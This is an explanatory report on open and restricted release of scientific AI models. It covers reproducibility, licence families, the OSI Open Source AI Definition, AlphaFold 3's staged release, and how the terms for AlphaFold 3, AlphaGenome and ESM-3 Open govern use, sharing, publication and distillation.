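# Open and restricted release of scientific AI models: licences, reproducibility and commercial use

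## The parts of a scientific AI release and three meanings of reproducibility

Scientific AI models learn from research data to predict things that laboratories would otherwise measure, such as the shape of a protein or the effect of a change in DNA. The universities, companies and institutes that build them decide which parts of a model other scientists receive, and on what terms. Some developers publish everything, while others publish a paper and keep the model on their own computers, or give it only to academics who agree not to use it commercially. Arguments over these choices intensified in May 2024, when Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 without its code. They gave approved academics access to the model six months later.

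AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs will bind to it. Finding the shape by experiment is slow. Growing the crystals for X-ray crystallography, a common method, can take weeks to months, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). A structure model takes the chain's sequence as text and returns a position for every atom, with an estimate of how reliable the prediction is. AlphaFold 3 also predicts the positions of DNA, RNA, ions and ligands around the protein. Ligands are small molecules that bind to the protein, and they include many drugs. Researchers call a model that predicts such joint structures a co-folding model. AlphaFold 3 starts with the atoms in random positions and gradually removes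 the randomness until one arrangement remains. It computes each step using its weights, which are numbers set by training on known structures.

### What a developer can release

A finished model of this kind comes apart into pieces, and a developer can publish or withhold each one:

- The paper, often with pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm that a person can read but a computer cannot run.
- Inference code, the software that runs an already trained model.
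- Weights, also called model parameters. Without them the inference code makes no useful predictions.
- Training code, the software that produces the weights from data.
- Training data, along with the scripts that select and clean it.
- Outputs, meaning the predictions themselves. The public database of structures from earlier AlphaFold models holds over 200 million entries, as the chemistry blog Macinchem's *alphafold 3 is out but* (2024) notes, so a biologist can often look up a structure without running anything.
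- A web server, where a visitor pastes in a sequence and gets a structure back.
- An API, a connection through which a user's own software sends requests to the model on the developer's computers. The user gets predictions and never receives the weights.

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) divides a release more finely, into 17 components, and distinguishes two properties that people often conflate when they call a model "open". Completeness is how many of the components the developer has released. Openness is whether each component's licence lets people freely use, change and share it. The framework has three classes. Class III requires the model's architecture (its layout, written as code), the final weights and some documentation. Class II adds the code for training, inference and evaluation. Class I adds the datasets, the code that prepared them and snapshots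 of the weights saved during training. A release with weights under restrictive terms doesn't qualify for any class, whatever else it includes, and this rule excludes AlphaFold 3.

### Rerunning, independent testing and retraining

Much of the argument about openness is an argument about reproducibility, and people use that word for at least three different jobs.

Rerunning means giving the original trained model the inputs from the paper and checking whether it produces the reported outputs. This catches mistakes in reporting but little else. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) points out that running the same code on the same data makes the same results more likely, but also repeats any error or bias in the code or data.

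In independent testing, someone else runs the authors' model on cases of their own choosing. For a structure model, these might be proteins whose shapes laboratories solved only after the training data ended. A chemist who wants to know whether the model will work on a new drug target cares far more about this than about rerunning. The tester also needs a good description of the training data, since a model can do well on a protein simply because that protein, or a close relative, was in the training set. Semmelrock and colleagues treat this overlap as a form of data leakage, a common reason why published machine-learning results do not hold up.

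Retraining means building the model again from the data and the method, then comparing its accuracy with the original's. Only retraining can show that the method in the paper produces the reported accuracy. The new weights are unlikely to match the originals, because training involves deliberate randomness and the arithmetic can vary between machines. Most university groups cannot afford to retrain a large model repeatedly.

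The three jobs call for different parts of a release:

| Part | Rerunning | Independent testing | Retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper and pseudocode | Supplies the reported results | Useful background | Needed |
| Inference code | Needed | Needed | Needed, or a rewrite from the paper |
| Weights | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Training code | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, or a rewrite from the paper |
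| Training data | Not needed | A description, to rule out leakage | Needed, or a close equivalent |
| Published outputs | For comparison | Enough only if they cover the new cases | For comparison |
| Web server or API | Partial substitute for code and weights | Partial substitute for code and weights | No help |

A server is only a partial substitute because its owner decides which inputs it accepts and how many. The public AlphaFold server takes a narrower range of ligands than the downloadable code, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* documentation. The "rewrite from the paper" entries also require a lot of work. Semmelrock and colleagues report that what researchers share as code is often pseudocode or a skeleton that will not run, and they cite a finding that only a third of researchers share their data and even fewer share their source code. Withholding is therefore fairly common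 in machine learning. They grade studies by what comes with them: text alone, text with code, text with data, or all three. Their scale has no separate grade for weights, which is a gap for a model as expensive to train as AlphaFold 3, because the weights are the part outsiders can least afford to recreate.

Writers use "reproducible" and "replicable" inconsistently, so readers need to check what each writer means. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society of computer scientists, awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed. In 2020 it swapped the meanings of two of them, as ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records. "Reproduced" now means that an independent group got the result with the authors' own materials, and "replicated" means that the group developed its materials from scratch. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning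 Research* (2020), a report on a programme at the NeurIPS conference, uses "replicable" for work that applies the same analysis to different data, which is closer to independent testing. In medicine, *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) uses "technical replicability" for getting identical results under identical conditions, and argues that this is only a small part of the goal.

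Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, sorted 101 papers on reproducibility by topic. About 17% concerned a second team using the original code and data, and about 16% a second team using different code or data. Only 4% dealt mainly with "adaptability", meaning running the original code on new data, and Raff and colleagues call this neglect one of the field's most glaring shortfalls. Adaptability is roughly the same as independent testing, the check that matters most to users of a scientific model, and reproducibility researchers have studied it least.

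### Licence families

Someone who has a file may still lack permission to use it. A licence is the permission that a rights holder gives to everyone else, and without one, copyright law generally reserves copying and adaptation to the owner. White and colleagues cite a count in which about 65% of the models and 72% of the datasets on Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, had no licence.

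Permissive licences come from software development. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let anyone inspect, change, redistribute and sell the code, as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it.

Creative Commons licences began with texts and images, and scientists now also use them for papers and data. The licences are built from modules that an author can combine. Attribution (BY) requires users to credit the author, share-alike (SA) requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to put it under the same terms, and non-commercial (NC) rules out commercial use. A company can therefore build a product on work released under CC BY, but not under CC BY-NC-SA. A separate instrument, CC0, waives the author's rights as far as the law allows.

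Custom terms of use are contracts that a developer drafts for one model. For example, Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) cover a model that interprets DNA sequences. They limit its weights, its outputs and anything derived from either to non-commercial use by non-commercial organisations. EvolutionaryScale's *Community License Agreement* likewise restricts the protein model ESM-3 Open, despite its name, to non-commercial organisations. Such terms restrict who may use a model as well as what it may be used for, so they exclude company scientists even when they have no product in mind.

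One model can carry several of these licences at once, as AlphaFold 3 does. Google DeepMind offers the source code under Apache 2.0, although its *AlphaFold 3* request form for the weights still gives the code's earlier licence, CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. The weights come under the Model Parameters Terms of Use, and the predicted structures under the Output Terms of Use. A researcher who publishes a prediction has to tell readers that the output terms still apply to it. The databases that the software searches have their own terms. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimentally determined structures, is under CC0, and the protein-sequence database UniProt is under CC BY 4.0. A company may therefore download the Protein Data Bank and adapt the code, but may not use the weights, without which the code is of little use.

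Lawyers have not settled whether a licence is the right instrument for weights. White and colleagues argue that weights are data, that software licences such as Apache 2.0 fit them badly, and that developers should use open-data licences instead. They call current practice an untested legal grey area. If copyright does not cover weights, a developer who wants to restrict them will have to rely on contract, which may be partly why restrictive developers make people accept terms before downloading.

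### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software and approves licences against it. On 28 October 2024 it announced a counterpart definition for AI. Brockmeier (2024) called it "somewhat controversial" that same week in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*. Version 1.0 is still current. Two years after its release, the OSI began a series of meetings on the definition's future (Open Source Initiative, *Open Source AI Salons*, 2026).

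Under the text that the Open Source Initiative adopted, an AI system is open source if its terms let people use it, study it, modify it and share it. They must be free to use it "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission". The developer also has to supply what a person would need to modify the system properly:

- the weights;
- the complete source code for training the system and running it;
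- "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

A non-commercial restriction keeps a release from counting as open source because open source licences must allow use for any purpose, including business. The earlier software definition has the same rule in clause 6, which bars licences from excluding any field of endeavour. Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) gives business and genetic research as its two examples of forbidden exclusions. The clause's stated aim is to stop "license traps" that keep commercial users out. Share-alike conditions are acceptable, so CC BY-NC-SA does not qualify because of its NC term.

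AlphaFold 3's weights would not qualify as open even without the non-commercial clause. Users must request them from Google, which grants access at its sole discretion, and recipients may not share them outside their own organisation. The public code package covers only inference and does not include the training code.

Most of the controversy has been about data. A developer can satisfy the definition while keeping some training data private, if that data cannot be shared and is described thoroughly. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, published on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier called the definition "terrible" and argued that a neural network's training data is its source code. The Open Source Initiative replies in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a page of answers to common questions, that people who modify a trained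 model do not necessarily need the original data, and that privacy law often forbids hospitals to share theirs. It also argues that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche.

Both sides have a point, and which one matters more depends on the task. Weights and code provide much of what is needed to adapt a model. For retraining, a description is a poor replacement for the data, and the OSI accepts that its definition does not require full reproducibility. The definition's exception for data that cannot be shared matters less for protein structures than for patient records, because the main archive of structures is already free to everyone.

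### Open source, open weights and available to academics

"Open source", as the Open Source Initiative (OSI) defines it, requires the weights, the code and the data information, all free for any use. "Open weights" means that anyone can download the trained model, but the training code and any account of the data may be missing, and the licence may still carry restrictions. The OSI's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) distinguishes the two by what each means for the four freedoms. In trial evaluations for the OSI's definition, volunteers passed OLMo, from the research institute AI2, and failed Meta's Llama 2, though the weights of both could be downloaded. "Available to academics" is narrower still, because the developer chooses who receives the weights, an arrangement known as gated access. Everyone else can use the model only through a server, if there is one.

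AlphaFold 3 belongs under the last label, but many reports of its November 2024 release called it open source, including BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source*. Richter's *Google DeepMind Open Sources AlphaFold 3* explained the term as meaning that researchers worldwide could download the code and apply the model, but applying it also required weights, and Google had to approve access to those. McKay's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia* was closer to the facts, but "open source for academia" is a contradiction because an open source licence cannot single out a group of users. The code was then under a non-commercial licence, so neither the code nor the weights were open source. The inference code later moved to Apache 2.0, which made the label correct for that code only.

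## How AlphaFold 3 was released

### AlphaFold 2

The first release of AlphaFold 3 looked restrictive compared with that of AlphaFold 2, the previous model, which anyone could download as soon as its paper came out. AlphaFold 2 had become well known in 2020 by dominating CASP, as Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* recounts. CASP is a blind contest in which programs predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet made public. DeepMind put AlphaFold 2's code online on 15 July 2021, and the first upload included the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (DeepMind, *LICENSE*, 2021).

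The weights had a stricter licence than the code, but anyone could download them without applying. In Google DeepMind's instructions from late 2021, a single script downloaded the weights and the databases that the software searches before each prediction. The weights made up 3.5 gigabytes of a total of about 2.2 terabytes. They were licensed under CC BY-NC 4.0, so a company could use the code but not the trained model. That licence still covered the weights dated 27 October 2021, but DeepMind later changed it to CC BY 4.0, allowing companies to use them.

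DeepMind also helped outsiders rerun its contest entry. It listed the database versions it had used at CASP and kept a setting that matched its contest configuration, even though this setting needed eight times as much computing for an average gain of 0.1 points on a 100-point accuracy scale. The released code matched the original's average accuracy on the contest proteins, but individual predictions could differ because DeepMind had run some of them with earlier versions of the software and had intervened by hand in others.

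The AlphaFold 2 package contained only inference code. DeepMind withheld the training code for both models, so AlphaFold 3 was no more closed than AlphaFold 2 in this respect.

DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, a European public institute for biological data, run the free *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, which now offers more than 260 million predictions. Under EMBL-EBI's *License and Disclaimer*, the predictions are available on CC BY 4.0 terms, so companies may use them as freely as universities.

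### The paper and the server, May 2024

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published the AlphaFold 3 paper in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The paper came with pseudocode and a detailed supplement on the method, but no code or weights.

Google gave outsiders access to AlphaFold 3 through AlphaFold Server, a website for non-commercial use only. Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* introduced it as a free and easy-to-use research tool. At launch it allowed ten requests a day, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, though Google later raised the limit.

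The restriction on ligands was more serious than the quota. Users had to pick from a fixed list of biological molecules and could not enter their own, so chemists couldn't test how well the model handled the drugs they were developing. Under the quota of ten requests a day, a set of 1,000 test cases would have taken more than three months.

Isomorphic Labs was already using the model to design drugs, both for its own projects and with pharmaceutical partners. Google mentioned this work in the announcement that introduced the server.

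Scientists protested in an open letter to *Nature*, whose editors wrote an editorial defending the decision to publish. Google DeepMind changed its plans within days, promising what a *Nature* news story excerpted by Human Progress called "an open-source version of the tool" within half a year. According to the story, the company had first argued that a server struck the right balance between giving researchers access and protecting commercial interests.

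### The release of 11 November 2024

Google DeepMind kept to the schedule and posted version 3.0.0 of the software on the code-sharing site GitHub on 11 November 2024, almost exactly six months after the paper. McKay noted that this was only weeks after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague John Jumper won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2.

Anyone could now download the inference code and use it non-commercially, but users had to apply for the weights. On the day of the release, Goddard (2024) wrote in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, a message to a mailing list at the University of California, San Francisco, that applicants had to submit a form and that approval took two to three days.

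Scientists who obtained the weights were no longer restricted in which ligands they could model. They could describe any small molecule in SMILES, a notation for writing chemical structures as text, or define its components themselves. They could also specify chemical bonds between a protein and a ligand, and supply their own alignments of related sequences instead of relying on the server's search. Google DeepMind lists all of these as features of the downloadable version. The number of predictions scientists could run now depended on their own hardware.

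That hardware is expensive. Google DeepMind officially supports two data-centre graphics processors, Nvidia's A100 and H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The software also needs a Linux machine with at least 64 gigabytes of RAM and up to a terabyte of disk space for the databases. For each prediction, it first searches the databases for related sequences and known structures, which is slow but needs no graphics processor. It then runs the model, which needs one. Users can run the two stages separately, so a laboratory can do the searches on an ordinary computer and book time on a graphics processor only for the second stage. A group without access to such a processor still has to rely on the server.

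The server and the downloaded software can also differ in how they search for related sequences. According to the release notes for *AlphaFold v3.0.2*, Google DeepMind added this discrepancy to its list of known issues. The model uses the search results as input, so the discrepancy could affect comparisons between predictions from the server and those from a local copy.

Google DeepMind has never released AlphaFold 3's training code, so outsiders find it hard to check whether the inference code prepares molecules in the same way as the software that trained the model. The inference code differed in at least two ways. The first update, version 3.0.1 of January 2025, changed how the code labelled one type of chemical bond and how it wrote the names of elements, in both cases to match training. The same update corrected the handling of atoms with two-letter symbols in ligands that users entered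 as SMILES. These atoms include chlorine and bromine, which are common in drugs, so the bug affected the kind of input that the server had excluded.

Version 3.0.2 followed in April 2026. It supports newer processors and can search the databases 10 to 30 times faster if users first split them into pieces. Google DeepMind thanked many people for suggestions and corrections in the notes to both updates. Neither update contained a new model, so users still get the one from November 2024. The company raises the first or second digit of the version number only for a new model, and the same weight files work with every 3.0 version.

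### Applying for the weights

The application is a Google form, and Google DeepMind requires accurate and up-to-date answers. It works as follows:

1. The applicant gives a full name, a country or region of residence and an email address at his or her organisation. The example on the form is a university address.
2. The applicant adds the email address of a Google account, which may be a private one. This account later serves as the login for the download.
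3. The applicant names the non-commercial organisation and its country, and links to its public website. If it has no website, another public page must confirm that it exists, such as a LinkedIn profile or an official company listing.
4. Google decides whether to grant access, at its sole discretion. It aims to respond within two to three business days.
5. A successful applicant logs in with the Google account and downloads the weights. Each file contains an identifier unique to that application.

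Google accepts applications from people at universities, non-profits, research institutes, educational and journalistic organisations and government bodies, so "academic access" is a slightly narrow description of the scheme. Staff at companies cannot apply, even for basic research.

If a copy of the weights turned up on a public website, Google could use the identifier to work out whose application it came from. The company may also keep the form and a time-stamped record of the applicant's downloads for what it calls "an extended period of time", to monitor compliance and investigate violations. It stores this record separately from the applicant's Google account, and deleting the account does not delete it.

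Applying for access involves a little paperwork and a short wait for a scientist at an established university. It is harder for people whose affiliation is difficult to classify, such as an academic who also works for a start-up, because Google alone decides who gets access.

### Changes in 2026

By June 2026 Google DeepMind had changed the inference code's licence from a non-commercial one to Apache 2.0. The date of the change is uncertain. A copy of the documentation online in April still listed the old licence, which suggests the change came in the spring. This is weak evidence, because the company does not update all its texts together, as the outdated request form shows.

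The AlphaFold 3 weights remained restricted to non-commercial use when the code moved to a permissive licence. AlphaFold 2 had the same combination in 2021, but anyone could download its weights, whereas users had to request those of AlphaFold 3. DeepMind later dropped the commercial restriction on the AlphaFold 2 weights, but had not done so for AlphaFold 3 two years after its paper.

In late July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. According to a summary of that report by the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), the company had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold paper's authors over the previous year. Some went to projects built on Gemini, Google's large language model, and others to work on enzymes, nuclear fusion or genomics, or to Isomorphic Labs. Nearly a quarter of the paper's full-time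 DeepMind authors had left the company. Jumper had announced in June that he was going to Anthropic, a rival AI developer, and two AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, went with him.

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science work, said that for nine years the company had built each project around one big scientific problem with a clear goal, such as protein folding. He said it now focuses on systems that run on Gemini and help scientists with many kinds of research, and that it aims to eventually automate parts of that research.

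The AlphaFold team was gone, but the public database and the prediction server stayed online, as Scientific American reported in August. The headline of Moon (2026), *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, therefore overstated what had happened. A company spokesperson told the magazine that many of the moves had taken place more than a year earlier, so the break-up was less sudden than the headlines suggested. Google DeepMind released AlphaFold version 3.0.2 during the break-up.

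The researchers the magazine interviewed were relaxed about the news. John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland who co-founded CASP, doubted that it would have "any serious impact on the usefulness of what they did", because other groups now do similar work. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School said that she would have made the same decision. Both were talking about the science rather than access to the models. Anyone may copy the AlphaFold 2 weights and host them elsewhere, so they would remain available if Google lost interest. New users of AlphaFold 3 can get the weights only from Google, so they depend on the company to keep processing applications after the people who built the model have moved on.

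Money may also have played a part. Scientific American mentions reports of tension within Google over Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away, because the model brought the company prestige but hardly any direct income. In August, Google announced that Hassabis would stop leading Google DeepMind and become chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Google nevertheless included AlphaFold 3 when it offered 200 European scientists access to its most advanced models on 14 October 2026, as Tech.eu's *Google to provide 200 European scientists access to its frontier models* (2026) reported. The package also includes AlphaGenome, the weather model WeatherNext, the coding agent AlphaEvolve and AlphaEarth Foundations, which maps the planet from satellite data. Google is adding $3 million in computing credits, according to Reuters' *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud to allow European researchers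 access to frontier models* (2026). The European Commission selects the scientists from researchers it already funds through RAISE, its programme for AI in science, according to trend.at's *Google KI für europäische Forscher verfügbar* (2026).

These scientists probably benefit more from the credits than from access to AlphaFold 3, because researchers at European universities could already request the weights for free but still had to find a suitable graphics processor to run them. If the Commission fills all 200 places, the credits will average $15,000 per person.

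## What the licence terms permit and forbid

Applicants who receive the AlphaFold 3 weights enter a contract with Google that covers the weights and every structure they predict with them. Google wrote different terms in December 2025 for the weights of AlphaGenome, its model for interpreting DNA, and EvolutionaryScale has its own licence for the protein model ESM-3 Open. All three sets of terms forbid commercial use, but they differ on whether a scientist may give the weights to a colleague elsewhere, use the model to look for drugs or train another model on its predictions.

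Code is now the least restricted part of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome. AlphaFold 3's inference code has moved to the Apache 2.0 licence, so a company may run it with weights it has trained itself. AlphaGenome's code is also under Apache 2.0. EvolutionaryScale uses a single licence for the code and weights of ESM-3 Open, so the licence's restrictions apply to both.

### Who may use the models, and for what

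Google DeepMind restricts AlphaFold 3 by type of organisation and by purpose, and a user has to satisfy both conditions. A university scientist meets the first but can still fail the second, because the company forbids use "in connection with any commercial activities, including research on behalf of commercial organizations". "On behalf of" fairly clearly describes a scientist doing a company's work, but "in connection with" could cover much more, such as a university project that might lead to a licensing deal.

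Google has kept its basic rule since the release. In April 2026, the request form still included the sentence about eligible organisations that The Decoder quoted in November 2024.

AlphaGenome has almost the same two conditions. Google DeepMind lets both individuals and non-commercial organisations use the model, whereas the AlphaFold 3 form requires the name of an organisation. The terms explicitly exempt journalism from the ban on commercial use, so a reporter at a commercial newspaper appears to qualify. Users may not rely on AlphaGenome for clinical purposes or medical advice. They must also confirm that they don't live in a country under a US embargo and that Google has never cut off their access to the model for breaking its terms.

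EvolutionaryScale is stricter about drug research than Google. Its licence limits ESM-3 Open to uses "not intended for or directed toward commercial advantage or monetary compensation", which on its own would allow a good deal of academic medical research. But the licence also bans any use in connection with discovering or developing a drug, including identifying a biological target, finding molecules that act on it, and choosing or improving a drug candidate. The ban has no exception for academics or charities, so a university group looking for a malaria treatment to give away would break the licence by using the model to pick a target.

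Google's key terms for AlphaFold 3 contain no equivalent ban, so an academic may study a drug target with the model as long as the work has no commercial connection. This matters because the model's main advance over AlphaFold 2 is that it predicts how other molecules bind to proteins.

### Passing on the weights

A scientist with the AlphaFold 3 weights may not give them to a colleague at another university, even one who would qualify for access. The colleague would have no right to use the copy, because Google DeepMind lets people use the weights only if they received them directly from Google. The scientist may share the weights within their own organisation, subject to the full terms.

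Universities disagree about what internal sharing the terms allow. Many run AlphaFold 3 on a cluster, a large set of computers shared by researchers from every department, and keeping one copy of the weights there for everybody would be convenient. Google seems to have anticipated this. On a second page of the request form, according to Boston University, Google asks whether the applicant intends to give other researchers in the organisation access, for instance through "a centrally managed computing cluster".

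Boston University nevertheless tells its researchers to answer "No" and says that each must request, download and use a personal copy to comply with the terms. Iowa State University adds users to an access list after they read and accept the terms on an internal form. Arizona State University used to keep the weights in a central location but stopped because of the terms, according to its *Alphafold 3 Usage on Sol*. Monash University installs Google DeepMind's software and the reference databases but has researchers obtain the weights themselves, so that they understand the legal limits on using the model.

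The stricter universities may be reading more into the terms than Google requires, but they have reason to be careful, because if a shared copy leaked, its identifier would point only to whoever had applied for it. Personal copies make each user responsible for their own, but they also create some extra work. Boston University warns that Google will reject staff who enter their university address as their Google account, and that the university's support team cannot help with the form or intervene after a refusal.

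Google's compliance record of a download would not show which proteins a laboratory had modelled, or for whom, because the software runs on the user's own computers. Users can ask to review or export their records.

AlphaGenome's weights can circulate much more freely. Google DeepMind lets non-commercial users modify them and share either the original or the modified version, provided they include the terms and a short notice and mark any changed files. Anyone who gives the weights to a particular person or organisation must make sure the recipient is non-commercial. That duty applies only to private transfers, which implies that a university may also post the weights publicly with the terms attached.

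EvolutionaryScale also permits redistribution for non-commercial purposes, as long as recipients get a copy of the licence and no company gets the model. A university could therefore adapt ESM-3 Open or AlphaGenome to a particular organism and share the result with other universities. The AlphaFold 3 terms forbid sharing adapted weights, because an adapted version would contain weights that only Google may supply.

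### Publishing predictions

Scientists may publish, share and adapt AlphaFold 3 predictions, but they must disclose any changes and give clear notice that further use is subject to Google's output terms. Someone who downloads a structure from a journal article's supplement therefore receives it with restrictions on its use, even if they never applied for the weights.

AlphaGenome users have the same duty, and Google DeepMind suggests fulfilling it by including the output terms with the data, along with a text file called "Legally Binding Terms of Use". Google does not claim to own the original predictions that people make with AlphaGenome, but it controls them through the contract. The contract also covers anything "substantially derived" from a prediction, including images, descriptions and further computer predictions. This could include a figure in a paper or a paragraph describing it.

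The AlphaGenome terms also distinguish between publishing a prediction and giving it to a company. A university scientist may not email predictions to a collaborator at a pharmaceutical firm, but the firm may still receive them through a scientific publication, an open source release or journalism. This exception protects the scientist who publishes, but it doesn't clearly give the firm permission to use the predictions, because they remain under the output terms after publication.

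EvolutionaryScale also limits ESM-3 Open's outputs to non-commercial purposes, and goes further by explicitly including any sequences or molecules that someone derives from them. The outputs include the model's structure tokens, the codes it uses to represent a protein's shape. The licence's rules on notices cover copies of the model and works based on it, but not published predictions. Readers of a paper could therefore easily use a sequence from ESM-3 Open without knowing that EvolutionaryScale had restricted it.

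For AlphaFold 3, the rules on outputs also depend on how a scientist ran the model. Many researchers want to put predicted structures into docking software, which tests how candidate drugs might fit into a protein. EMBL-EBI's training course explains that predictions from AlphaFold Server may not be used in docking or screening tools. On GitHub, SuhasSrinivasan (2024), in *Do the terms of the open-source version allow use with automated systems?*, asked whether this ban also covered the downloadable version, because its output terms did not mention it explicitly. Augustin Žídek, the engineering lead for the release, replied that the team would have to consult its lawyers.

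Google banned docking in one set of terms but not in the terms for the downloadable version, so the ordinary reading is that it permits docking with that version. But the engineer in charge wasn't willing to confirm this, and a scientist planning months of work on a drug target would want clearer confirmation.

### Training other models on the outputs

A restriction on a model's weights would be easy to get around if anyone could train a new model on its outputs. In this technique, called distillation, a developer runs the existing model on many inputs, saves its predictions and trains another model to reproduce them. The new model can acquire much of the original's ability without its developer copying the weights. Developers who want to keep control of a model therefore often regulate distillation in the contract.

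Google DeepMind bans the use of AlphaFold 3's outputs to train models for "biomolecular structure prediction similar to AlphaFold 3". The ban applies to academics too, even if they would release the new model for free. AlphaFold Server users must accept a similar rule. The ban covers only the outputs, so it doesn't stop anyone from building a similar model from the published method and public experimental data.

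AlphaFold 3's terms forbid using its predictions to train "similar" models, but "similar" is open to interpretation. A new co-folding model trained on those predictions clearly breaks the rule. A model trained on them to estimate how strongly a drug binds is harder to classify, because it predicts binding strength instead of structure. A researcher could reasonably argue that such a model is permitted if it is non-commercial.

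Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), which covered the web version, prohibited training similar models for predicting the effects of genetic variants. Google's terms for the model's weights, issued six months later in December, instead treat such a model as a derivative of AlphaGenome. The definition includes any model created by transferring patterns from AlphaGenome's weights, operations or outputs so that the new model performs similarly. It explicitly covers distillation, whether the developer uses synthetic data generated by AlphaGenome or its intermediate representations (the numbers inside the network as it processes a sequence).

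A model distilled from AlphaGenome comes under the same non-commercial terms as AlphaGenome, much as a share-alike licence applies to adapted works. A university could distil a smaller version that runs on cheaper hardware and share it with other universities, but it could not publish that version under the MIT licence and let companies use it.

The terms permit distillation only indirectly, though. Google DeepMind's summary at the top of the document bans training models "other than as expressly permitted", and no later clause expressly permits training. A reader has to infer the permission from the rules that let people use, modify and distribute derivatives, which by definition include distilled models. The terms are even less favourable to someone who trains a model on AlphaGenome's outputs for an unrelated task. That model doesn't perform similarly to AlphaGenome, so it falls outside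 the clause on distilled models, and the general ban on training may apply. Google probably didn't intend to treat an unrelated model more strictly than a copy of its own, but the text allows that reading.

EvolutionaryScale bans users from training any other large language model, any technology for predicting protein structures, or any similar third-party model on ESM-3 Open's outputs. Users may use the outputs to improve ESM-3 Open and versions derived from it. InstaDeep, an AI company owned by the drug maker BioNTech, permits distilled models only if they are non-commercial and open-sourced, which is closer to Google's approach with AlphaGenome.

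All these rules are contract terms, so they clearly bind anyone who accepted them to get a model. It is less clear how far they bind someone who only finds a prediction in a paper and never agreed to the terms.

### Changing and ending the terms

AlphaGenome users hold the weights on their own computers but can lose the right to use them. Google DeepMind may change the terms at any time. Changes generally take effect 14 days after it posts them, but those made for legal reasons or relating to functionality apply immediately. Users who disagree with a change must stop using the model, and they are responsible for checking for updates to the terms.

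Google may also end all of a user's rights for breaking the terms, "among other reasons". The user must then delete the weights, the predictions and anything derived from either, including a distilled model. A laboratory that lost its rights could no longer rerun the analysis in its own published paper and would have to destroy its copy of the paper's underlying data. Google's liability to the user for all claims is limited to $500.

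AlphaGenome's API terms are stricter than its weights terms in one respect. If Google DeepMind cuts off an API user for breaking the terms, for a legal reason or because it believes the user has caused harm, the user must also tell everyone who received the predictions, except scientific journals, to delete them. The weights terms require users to delete only the copies they control.

EvolutionaryScale also reserves the right to amend its licence. It promises reasonable efforts to notify users of material changes that may hurt them, but sets no fixed notice period. The licence borrows much of its wording from Apache 2.0, including a clause that ends the patent licence of anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent. But it omits the terms "perpetual" and "irrevocable", which Apache 2.0 applies to its copyright licence.

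The table compares the main restrictions with those in the two common permissive licences, MIT and Apache 2.0. These two share a column because they are similar, although only Apache 2.0 contains an explicit patent licence and requires people to mark the files they change.

| Question | AlphaFold 3 weights | AlphaGenome weights | ESM-3 Open | MIT or Apache 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may use the model? | People at non-commercial organisations, after Google approves them | Individuals and non-commercial organisations | Non-commercial users | Anyone |
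| May academics use it to look for drugs? | Yes, without a commercial connection | Yes, without a commercial connection or clinical use | No | Yes |
| May users pass on the weights? | Only within their organisation | Yes, for non-commercial use under the same terms | Yes, for non-commercial use under the same licence | Yes, with the licence text |
| May users publish predictions? | Yes, with notice of the output terms | Yes, with notice of the output terms | Yes, for non-commercial purposes | Yes |
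| May users train similar models on predictions? | No | Apparently yes, but the new model comes under the same terms | No, except versions of ESM-3 Open | Yes |

### One university lab and its drug target

To see how the AlphaFold 3 terms work in practice, suppose that a university lab wants to know whether a small molecule could block a protein that helps tumours grow. The university and a cancer charity pay for the work. The lab's professor applies for the weights, Google approves the application, and a doctoral student predicts the structure of the protein with several molecules bound to it.

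The lab may do all of this because it belongs to a non-commercial organisation, nobody is doing the work for a company, and Google's terms do not forbid academics from studying drug targets. The same work would already have breached EvolutionaryScale's licence.

The student may use the professor's copy of the weights if the university's own rules allow it. A collaborator at another university must apply for the weights separately, though the lab may send that person the predicted structures with the required notice. The lab may not use the predictions to train its own structure model. It is uncertain whether the lab may run the structures through docking software. If the student had made the predictions on AlphaFold Server, the terms would have forbidden docking outright.

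#### The lab publishes the structure

Google allows a lab to publish a structure predicted by AlphaFold 3 in a paper's supplement, as long as the lab discloses any changes it made to the structure and tells readers that the output terms apply. Google DeepMind also asks anyone who publishes findings from the model's code, weights or outputs to cite the *Nature* paper on AlphaFold 3.

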